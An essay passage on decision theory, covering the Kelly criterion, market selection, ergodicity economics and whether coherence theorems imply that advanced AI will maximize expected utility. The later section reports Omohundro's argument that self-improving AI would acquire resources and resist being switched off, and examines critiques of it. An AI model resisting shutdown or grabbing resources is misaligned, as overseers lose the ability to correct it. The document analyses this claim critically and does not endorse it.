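After two rounds she has $225, $90, $90 or $36, with equal probability. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, so the average is $110.25, but in three of the four cases she has lost money. One head and one tail multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player, who gets about as many heads as tails, loses about 5.1% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, while a player who got 50 heads has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players have more than they started with, and a few of them account for nearly all of the average.

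### The Kelly criterion

She does better if she bets only part of her wealth in each round and keeps the rest in cash. If she bets a share f, heads multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. Starting from $100, the results after 100 rounds are:

| Share bet each round | Average result | Result with 50 heads |
|---|---|---|
| All | $13,150 | $0.52 |
| 1/2 | $1,181 | $100 |
| 1/4 | $346 | $186 |
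| 1/8 | $186 | $159 |

In 1956 John Kelly, a colleague of the information theorist Claude Shannon, worked out which share makes wealth grow fastest. His rule, now called the Kelly criterion, is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. For this coin, that means choosing f to maximize

½ · log(1 + 0.5f) + ½ · log(1 − 0.4f),

which is highest at f = 1/4. The logarithm appears because each round multiplies her wealth, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Over many rounds, the average of these logarithms settles down to its expected value, so the share with the highest expected logarithm gives the fastest growth.

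Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, traces logarithmic utility back to Daniel Bernoulli, who introduced it in about 1730 to address the St Petersburg game. Bernoulli thought it a plausible account of what money is worth to people, with each doubling of wealth adding the same amount of utility. Kelly, and later Leo Breiman, justified it instead by how wealth grows over time. A Kelly bettor nonetheless acts like an expected utility maximizer with logarithmic utility.

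### Samuelson's objection

Breiman's results imply that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly overtake anyone who follows a substantially different strategy. As Ross (1999) recounts, this led some writers to suggest that any other strategy would be irrational. The economist Paul Samuelson attacked this view in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971).

Suppose a Kelly bettor bets a quarter of her wealth each round and another player bets everything. After 100 rounds she is ahead with a probability of about 96%. But he is so far ahead in the other 4% of cases that his average wealth across all cases is 38 times hers. With more rounds, his chance of being ahead shrinks towards zero, but the ratio of his average wealth to hers keeps growing. If his utility is proportional to money, betting everything has the highest expected utility however long the game lasts.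 In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), Samuelson concedes that the log maximizer will very probably beat him, but denies that this is a reason to abandon his own tastes for risk.

Hardly anyone has the bolder player's tastes, which are reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. Samuelson's point is more persuasive for cautious people. Someone whose utility from wealth w is −1/w would bet about an eighth of her wealth on the coin. Her wealth typically grows more slowly than the Kelly bettor's, but she loses less in a bad run.

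A Kelly bettor can lose heavily even over many favorable bets. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes a simulation of 700 bets, each with an average return of $1.14 per dollar. Starting from $1,000, the Kelly bettor finished with more than $100,000 in 166 of 1,000 trials, while someone who bet half as much did so in only one. But the Kelly bettor lost more than half her money in 84 trials, compared with 10 for the half-Kelly bettor, and finished with $18 in her worst trial.

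Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct but replies that the strategy remains valuable for investors who want long-run growth and can tolerate the swings. The economist Harry Markowitz thought it fair to say that the Kelly investor does better "in the long run", since there almost surely comes a time after which she is ahead forever. He added that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay needn't follow her. David Luenberger derived growth maximization from preferences, but his investors care only about the infinite tail of a sequence, so no change to a finite stretch of it matters to them. A person saving for retirement does care about a finite stretch, so the growth result gives her no reason to prefer logarithmic utility to the other utility functions that the four axioms allow.

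### Do mistaken traders go broke?

Competition may determine who ends up with wealth, whatever people want from it. Armen Alchian suggested in 1950 that markets select profitable firms, whether or not anyone in those firms calculates how to make a profit. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who drive prices away from their proper level must buy high and sell low, and so lose money. Economists now use the term "market selection hypothesis" for the idea that markets favour traders with more accurate beliefs.

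Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved versions of the market selection hypothesis for complete markets, in which people can buy a ticket on every possible event. Suppose a fair coin is tossed in each period, and people can buy tickets that pay on heads or on tails. Ann correctly believes that the chance of heads is 0.5, and Bob believes it is 0.6. Both have logarithmic utility, so each divides their spending on tickets in proportion to their beliefs. Whatever the prices are, Bob gets 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as much per dollar spent as Ann after heads, and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as much after tails.

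One head and one tail multiply Bob's wealth relative to Ann's by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it typically falls by about 2% a period. This rate is the relative entropy of the truth and Bob's belief, a measure of how far apart they are:

½ · ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ · ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

If Ann and Bob start equally rich, Bob has 13% as much as Ann after 100 periods with 50 heads, and about a billionth as much after 1,000 periods with 500 heads.

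The result doesn't depend on logarithmic utility. Let P be the probability that a trader gave at the start to the exact sequence of heads and tails that has occurred, c what the trader now spends, and u′(c) the value to the trader of one more dollar of spending. Everyone faces the same ticket prices, and each trader buys tickets until another one would not be worth its price. If Ann and Bob are equally patient, this implies

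u′(c) for Ann / u′(c) for Bob = k · (P for Bob / P for Ann),

where k is a constant. Bob's beliefs are less accurate, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. For the left-hand side to shrink too, either an extra dollar must become worthless to Ann or it must become infinitely valuable to Bob. If there is a limit to total wealth, Ann can't become rich enough for an extra dollar to be worthless. So Bob's spending must fall towards zero. If both had a utility of −1/c, they would bet less on their disagreement, and his spending relative to hers would fall by about 1% a period instead of 2%, but he would still vanish.

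A trader who learns can still lose out to others. Suppose Carol starts out thinking every possible bias of the coin equally likely, and conditionalizes on each toss. Her beliefs approach the truth, but while she is learning she makes worse bets than Ann. With equal starting wealth, logarithmic utility and equal numbers of heads and tails, she has 12% of Ann's wealth after 100 periods and about 1% after 10,000. Blume and Easley show that among people who learn in this way, the market favours those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate.

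### How mistaken traders survive

Bob may do better than Ann if she is less patient. Suppose she values each period at 96% of the one before, and he values it at 99%. She spends her wealth sooner, which reduces it relative to his by about 3% a period. This is more than the 2% he loses through his mistake, so her share of wealth shrinks towards zero even though her beliefs are exactly right.

Markets may also lack the tickets that would let accurate traders profit from other people's mistakes. Blume and Easley show that the market selection hypothesis can fail in this case, and that people's attitudes to risk can then affect who survives. For example, someone who wrongly fears losing her job may save more than her colleagues and end up richer than them, if nobody can bet against her on whether she keeps it.

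In 1990 and 1991, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann published models of "noise traders", who trade on mistaken beliefs. Overly optimistic noise traders buy more of a risky asset, so they can earn more than accurate investors if risky assets pay more on average. Accurate investors who may need their money soon hesitate to bet against noise traders, whose opinions could become even more extreme before prices correct.

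With the coin that adds 50% or removes 40%, a mistaken belief can make wealth grow faster. A cautious woman with a utility of −1/w and accurate beliefs bets an eighth of her wealth. Her neighbour has the same utility function but wrongly thinks that the chance of heads is 5/9, so he bets a quarter, which happens to be the Kelly share. His wealth typically grows by 0.62% a round, compared with 0.47% for hers. The theorem doesn't apply, because they are both betting against the coin at fixed odds and not trading with each other.

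Jaroslav Borovička found another exception in 2020. In the standard models, the same number measures a person's dislike of risk and her dislike of uneven spending over time. Recursive preferences separate these attitudes. Borovička showed that traders with such preferences and mistaken beliefs can survive alongside accurate traders, or even end up with nearly all the wealth. A trader who overestimates the return on her investments may therefore save more, if she doesn't mind postponing her spending.

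### Survival, rationality and welfare

Even where the market selection theorem holds, it gives little support to the axioms. Bob maximizes expected utility, and his credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.4 in tails obey the laws of probability. He still vanishes, because he is wrong about the coin. Ann can vanish too, because she is impatient, and impatience violates none of the axioms. Since every trader in the theorem maximizes expected utility, it doesn't show whether markets would drive out people with preferential gaps or people who show the Allais pattern.

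Survival in the market also doesn't measure how well someone's life goes. An impatient person who spends her money early may be glad that she did. Bob accepts every trade willingly because each one benefits him by his own credences. The usual welfare standard judges trades by each person's own beliefs, so by that standard the market serves him well even as it ruins him. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a different welfare standard for people who disagree about the facts, and uses it to compare complete markets with markets that restrict trade. The restrictions that protect people like Bob also weaken the market selection that was supposed to remove them.

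### Growth instead of expected utility

In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters rejects the starting point of these models, arguing that economics has confused two kinds of average. An expected value averages over everything that might happen at one time, but a person lives through only one sequence of events. A quantity is ergodic if its average over possible states equals its average over time. The velocity of a gas molecule is ergodic because following one molecule for long enough gives the same average as measuring them all at once. Wealth in the coin game isn't ergodic, since the average over players grows by 5% a round while almost every player's wealth shrinks.

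Peters proposes that people should maximize the growth rate of their wealth over time. How they should rank bets then depends on how wealth changes. If a coin adds $50 or removes $40 whatever a person's wealth, a typical player gains the expected value of $5 a round, so she should rank bets by expected money, which amounts to linear utility. If gains and losses are percentages of wealth, she should rank bets by the expected logarithm of wealth. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) extends this matching of utility functions to other kinds of growth.

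In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, utilities describe a person's own preferences, and two people in the same situation can reasonably have different ones. For Peters, the situation determines the utility function, and a person should change it when her situation changes. He also complained in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) that people can abuse the freedom to choose a utility function to justify reckless behaviour.

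### The Copenhagen experiments

In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), Meder, Rabe and colleagues in Copenhagen tested whether people do change their utility functions in this way. They analysed the choices of 18 people, who each spent two days gambling in a brain scanner. Participants started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and first learned how nine images affected their wealth. On one day each image added or removed a fixed amount, and on the other it multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor. Each day they then made 312 choices between pairs of fifty-fifty gambles on these images, without seeing the results. At the end of the day, the computer picked ten of their chosen gambles at random and applied the outcomes to their wealth.

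The researchers estimated how cautious each person was on a scale where 0 is linear utility and 1 is logarithmic utility. Growth maximizers would score 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, respectively. Choices fit the theory less well in the 25 trials where the two utility functions predicted different choices. In those trials, people chose as logarithmic utility predicts 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% of the time on the additive day, although linear utility predicts that they would mostly choose the other gamble on the additive day.

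Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, ran a larger, preregistered version with 58 people. Participants could now see their wealth, and each of their 160 choices per session changed it immediately. The group estimates were 0.10 for additive gambles and 1.06 for multiplicative ones, and all 58 people were more cautious with multiplicative gambles. People who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be so in the other. Peters co-wrote the paper with Oliver Hulme, who worked on the first experiment, and others, so this isn't an independent replication. In a separate experiment, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) found more caution with multiplicative gambles only when people had to decide quickly.

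### The economists' replies

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions, even for a choice made only once, so its meaning doesn't depend on averages over time or over people. The proof by calibration supports this, since it uses only an agent's preferences between lotteries.

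They also give a case where the growth rate is a bad guide. Someone with $10,000 chooses between two processes that each run for three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 in each round for certain, so she ends up with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies her wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by 10^−200,000. With probability above 99.9%, B leaves her with $10 million. But B has the lower growth rate, because the average power of ten per round is −3 for A and about −19 for B.

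A defender of Peters can reply that B would ruin her over enough rounds, and that his theory concerns the long run. The example has only three rounds, but many real decisions are also repeated only a few times. The example also counts against logarithmic utility itself, which treats an almost total loss as so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs near-certain wealth.

The last round of a game causes another difficulty. Suppose someone has $1,000 and one toss left. A coin that adds $500 or removes $400 is then the same lottery as one that adds 50% or removes 40%. If she still follows the rule for each kind of game, she accepts the additive coin and refuses the multiplicative one. Her choices therefore depend on more than outcomes and their probabilities, contrary to what the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes. Peters could reply that life rarely has a last round, but the objection would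 still apply to laboratory games.

Doctor and colleagues criticized an early version of the Copenhagen experiment on similar grounds. Participants received only a final payout, so expected utility theory should apply to that payout and not to each gamble separately. Multiplicative gambles are also harder to work out, and people tend to be more cautious when the odds are unclear. Skjold and colleagues reduced this second problem by showing people their wealth throughout. The first problem remains because they compare growth maximization with a version of expected utility theory that applies one fixed utility function to wealth in every round. Their results are good evidence against that version, but a person with stable preferences about her final payout might also treat the two games differently.

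Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, objects that the theory makes few testable predictions. He considers an investor dividing her money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. Growth maximization and expected utility theory recommend these shares for the risky asset:

(μ − r)/σ² and (μ − r)/(γσ²),

where γ measures how much she dislikes risk. The shares are the same if γ is 1, which is logarithmic utility. If the risky asset returns 5 percentage points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20%, growth maximization tells everyone to invest 125% of their wealth in it, borrowing the extra. Someone with a γ of 3 would invest about 42%.

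Toda accepts that this is a testable prediction, but he argues that the theory is of no use once the investor also earns a salary and decides how much to spend each year. Economists can solve that problem with standard methods. The theory's limitation is serious because most people save in order to spend. But "pseudoscience" seems too strong for a theory whose predictions people have tested, even if only in simple games.

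The theory also makes predictions about choices between payment dates. Suppose one option always pays $100 after 5 weeks, and another pays $100 after either 1 week or 9, with equal chances. Over many repetitions both average $20 a week, so a growth maximizer is indifferent. Someone who values money 10% less for each week of delay prefers the uncertain date, because it is worth about $64 to them now and the fixed date about $59. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) argues that in such cases no utility function of wealth can make the expected value match the growth rate over time, so the two theories can't be equivalent here.

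## What the theorems prove and how AI risk arguments cite them

Models of market selection assume that traders maximize expected utility. Some writers on AI predict that advanced AI systems will too. They argue that any other kind of system is open to exploitation, and that a sufficiently capable system would not be.

### From vulnerabilities to expected utility

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave this argument in a talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). He thought it would be hard to show that an AI with a complicated history must obey a list of axioms, and more convincing to show what it would lose by disobeying them. He started from what he called vulnerabilities, which use up a system's space, time, matter or energy for no benefit. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste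 time and fuel driving in circles. Choices with uncertain outcomes bring further vulnerabilities, such as Dutch books. Omohundro claimed as a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities "must behave as a rational economic agent", meaning one that maximizes expected utility.

Omohundro also gave a reason to expect AI systems to remove their own vulnerabilities. Evolution produces rational behaviour only in situations that occur. A bird once spent hours attacking its reflection in the bumper of his family's car, because its ancestors hadn't met shiny bumpers. A system that can rewrite itself could search for its weaknesses in advance and remove them. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that such systems would be driven to clarify their goals and "represent them as economic utility functions". Unless their designers took steps to prevent it, they would also acquire resources and protect themselves,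 since a chess program, for example, can't win games if someone switches it off.

The other main source is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for many years. He imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. If the administrator pays for the transplant instead of ten machines, he saves 29 fewer people for the same money. To avoid this kind of waste, he has to choose as if he put a single price on a life, though this is only roughly true because some options may cost more than he has left in the budget. He need not have such a price in mind, and he may find the idea repugnant.

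Yudkowsky thinks many results show that if an agent doesn't defeat its own purposes in some particular way, we can view it as consistent in some corresponding way. He concludes that expected utility is the best interim guess about how a very capable AI would look to us. Perfect consistency takes too much computation, so the AI would still make mistakes, but we may not be able to spot them if it is much more capable than we are.

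Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his examples are not theorems but "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". In one, which resembles the money pumps for Independence, a person with Allais's preferences pays a penny to flip a switch before a coin toss and another penny to flip it back afterwards. Unlike Gustafsson's pump, this works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. For the general claim, Yudkowsky refers readers to Wald's complete class theorem, which he calls "the real argument".

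### Thornley's review

In 2023 Thornley went through the theorems that writers on AI cite. He put the argument roughly like this:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to choose dominated options unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't choose dominated options.
3. So we will be able to represent them as maximizing expected utility.

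Thornley argues that the first premise is false, because none of the cited theorems establishes it.

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Does it concern dominated choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Four axioms on preferences over lotteries | The preferences maximize some expected utility | No |
| Savage | Seven postulates on preferences over acts | The same, with a unique probability | No |
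| Bolker–Jeffrey | A complete, transitive ranking of propositions, and further axioms | The same, with many possible probabilities | No |
| Dutch book theorems | Credences set betting prices | Credences that violate the probability axioms allow a sure loss | Yes, but only for credences |
| Cox | One number for the plausibility of each claim | Plausibilities can be rescaled into probabilities | No |
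| Complete class | A loss for every result, averaged over chance | Every undominated rule is best under some prior | Yes, but only for agents who have such losses |

Some of Savage's postulates resemble dominance principles, but he assumes them. He doesn't prove that an agent who violates the other postulates will choose something dominated.

Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities, but Thornley finds two gaps in the derivation. The derivation leaves out Continuity, and it assumes that an agent without circular preferences can rank all its options in a single order, which the woman with the two job offers can't do. For choices between lotteries, Omohundro described his argument as a simpler version of one that the economist Jerry Green published in 1987. Green assumed every axiom except Independence, for which he claimed to give only qualified support.

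*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecasts, makes the mistake Thornley describes. It credits von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with showing that ways of deciding other than maximizing expected utility are exploitable. But its main objection is that such a result wouldn't imply that an AI would be driven to become an expected utility maximizer.

Gustafsson's money pumps come closest to what the first premise requires, since they aim to cover all four axioms. Thornley notes that they rest on disputable premises, such as Decision-Tree Separability, and that most of the AI writing predates Gustafsson's money pumps. Thornley's policy for agents with gaps in their preferences violates Decision-Tree Separability and keeps those agents safe from money pumps.

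### A looser sense of "coherence theorem"

Several readers replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky uses the term for any result that connects some kind of self-defeating behaviour with some kind of inconsistency. Such results exist, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in response. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any situation to any other, and it never pays more than it receives on a round trip. If it would pay $2 to move from A to B and $1 to move from B to C, it must demand at least $3 to move from C back to A.

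Thornley accepted that this is a theorem, but it rules out only circular preferences. Someone who would have to be paid $5 to give up the school for the ship, and $5 to give up the ship for the school, loses nothing on a round trip, so she passes Shah's test. Yet no utility function gives each job a higher value than the other.

Shah also thought the criticism unfair to the people Thornley quoted, since a one-sentence summary of a theorem always leaves out some of its conditions, and they could have added "for agents with complete preferences". This is a reasonable defence of them, but it doesn't support the prediction, because with that condition added we would need a separate reason to expect an AI to have complete preferences.

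John Wentworth had earlier defended Yudkowsky's essay on other grounds. He said critics wrongly assume that the main coherence theorem is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which takes probabilities as given. He preferred the complete class theorem and Savage's theorem, which derive probabilities. But deriving probabilities doesn't remove the other assumptions, such as Completeness.

Wentworth thought the matter was far from settled. Economists have shown that an idealized financial market, which wastes nothing, need not behave like a single expected utility maximizer. The theorems also assume that an agent wants more of some resources, which has to be argued for separately. Wentworth thought the "real" coherence theorem had yet to be discovered, and that the best evidence for expected utility was that so many different results point towards it.

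Yudkowsky makes the same point by comparing the theorems to many spotlights on one structure. The argument has some force for probability, since betting, accuracy and Cox's functional equations are quite different starting points. It has much less force for preferences, because the representation theorems all assume Completeness, Wald's theorem builds it into the losses, and the results about credences put no condition on preferences. We therefore can't learn much about preferences from the number of theorems.

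### Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth and David Lorell model a system whose action at each step determines its next state, with no randomness. A policy specifies an action for every state and time, and is judged only by the final state it leads to. Wentworth and Lorell show that some policies are optimal only if all final states are valued equally.

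Suppose there are three states, in which the system has an anchovy, a mushroom or an onion pizza, and it can swap its pizza for any other at every step. Its policy is to keep whatever it has. If it starts with anchovy, it passes up mushroom, so the policy can be optimal only if anchovy is at least as good as mushroom. If it starts with mushroom, it passes up anchovy, so mushroom must also be at least as good as anchovy. The same goes for the other pairs, so the policy can be optimal only if all three pizzas are equally good.

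The general proof works backwards from the final states, assigning each earlier state the value of the best final state the system can still reach from it. An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value available, so if it sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A at the same step, the two must be equally valuable. When such ties connect all the final states, the only possible valuation is the trivial one, which values them all equally.

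So not every policy maximizes something interesting, at least if we can consider what the system would do from every starting point. But the theorem assumes a world without uncertainty, so it has no bearing on how a system should weigh probabilities. It also allows preferential gaps. Suppose the woman can move freely between the school, the school with an extra dollar, and the ship. She leaves the ordinary school job for the better-paid one, and otherwise stays where she is. This is optimal if the ship and the better-paid school are equally good and the ordinary school is worse, so the theorem doesn't rule out her gap.

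It also does not connect failing to maximize with making dominated choices. An earlier essay by Wentworth and Lorell, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), describes an agent that prefers anchovy when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom. They accept that such an agent need not follow a dominated strategy, but argue that it would often do better to fill in the gaps in its preferences.

### The twitching robot

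The toy theorem assumes that the system has preferences only over final outcomes. If its preferences can cover the whole sequence of events, keeping the same pizza throughout can be what it most prefers.

In 2018 Shah objected to the argument from coherence to danger because some utility function over histories fits any behaviour. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximizes expected utility perfectly if its utility function has a value of 1 when it does exactly what it in fact does in each situation, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. So we learn nothing about what an AI will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility. In particular, we can't conclude that it will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, want resources or resist being switched off.

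This is the problem of how finely to describe outcomes, which came up with the coffee drinker, and we can again address it by restricting what the utility function may depend on. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She has been money-pumped if only her final location counts, but not if her time in Paris counts too. So we need to know what an agent cares about before we can call its behaviour wasteful.

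Wentworth objected that calling all behaviour utility maximization is very misleading. If we assume that a system wants to conserve some resource, such as energy, and it could have reached the same state using less, then it has wasted some, however we describe its behaviour. Shah agreed, and also accepted that the claim that a system maximizes utility has content once we know what the system would do in other situations. He was criticizing the attempt to derive danger from the assumption of intelligence alone. It may be easy to say which resources matter for a particular system, but the axioms don't specify them.

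### Pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people concluded too much from Shah's argument. Even if every behaviour is *possible* for an expected utility maximizer, some may be much more likely than others. And a system isn't coherent just because an outsider can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour, since coherence also depends on the system's actual preferences.

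Her example is a bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for agreeing that its owner will use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had for $5. An observer could suppose that the bot wanted this series of transactions. But if it really wants its owner to have a good membership and to keep her money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two. If the bot can't notice this, its owner or its makers can, and a better bot may replace it anyway.

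Grace expects such corrections to leave the system with goals much like those it started with, but more consistent. A system that trades a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It probably won't acquire an unrelated goal, such as riding a dolphin. Removing the conflict should also make the system pursue its goals more forcefully, since a system that works against itself has less effect on the world.

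She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans still show the Allais pattern after hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests the pressure can be weak. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that it may not apply to systems without preferences of the relevant kind.

Grace's answer to Shah seems right, but the pressure she describes lasts only as long as the waste that causes it. The gym bot has a reason to stop paying a dollar for nothing. An agent with preferential gaps that never accepts a worse version of something it has turned down already avoids such waste, so this pressure wouldn't make its preferences complete. Grace gives us some reason to expect agents to waste less, and perhaps to pursue goals more strongly, but no reason to expect them to have a single utility function.

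### Required by rationality or likely in a machine

Someone predicting what an AI will be like can't use Gustafsson's "no rational luck" premise, because whether a weakness survives depends on how often it causes a loss, how large the loss is and how hard the weakness is to fix. An AI that will never face the hundred million offers of the million-dollar pump has little to gain from being immune to it.

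Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) examines the argument as a prediction and traces it to Omohundro and Yudkowsky. It concludes that the argument fails, but that working out why helps show how we should model advanced AI. Omohundro's reason for the prediction applied to systems that examine and rewrite themselves. Training by reward is more like the evolution of his bird, because it directly corrects only the mistakes that come up. A trained system might still generalize from those corrections or go on to improve itself, but that is a further claim about the system that no theorem in the table implies.

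People still use the argument. A post on the forum LessWrong about the Independence axiom linked to Yudkowsky's essay as recently as March 2026. In another discussion there, *Are there other better theories of rational agents?*, one participant defends expected utility theory by saying that it has made many accurate predictions in economics and game theory, and another asks for three examples. A participant also says that the argument for human extinction needs "a bucket of other premises" besides the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Shah made a similar point to Thornley in 2023, saying that no one can argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone, because they must also show that the AI will have goals. He thinks there are plausible arguments that it will, and that they don't depend on coherence.
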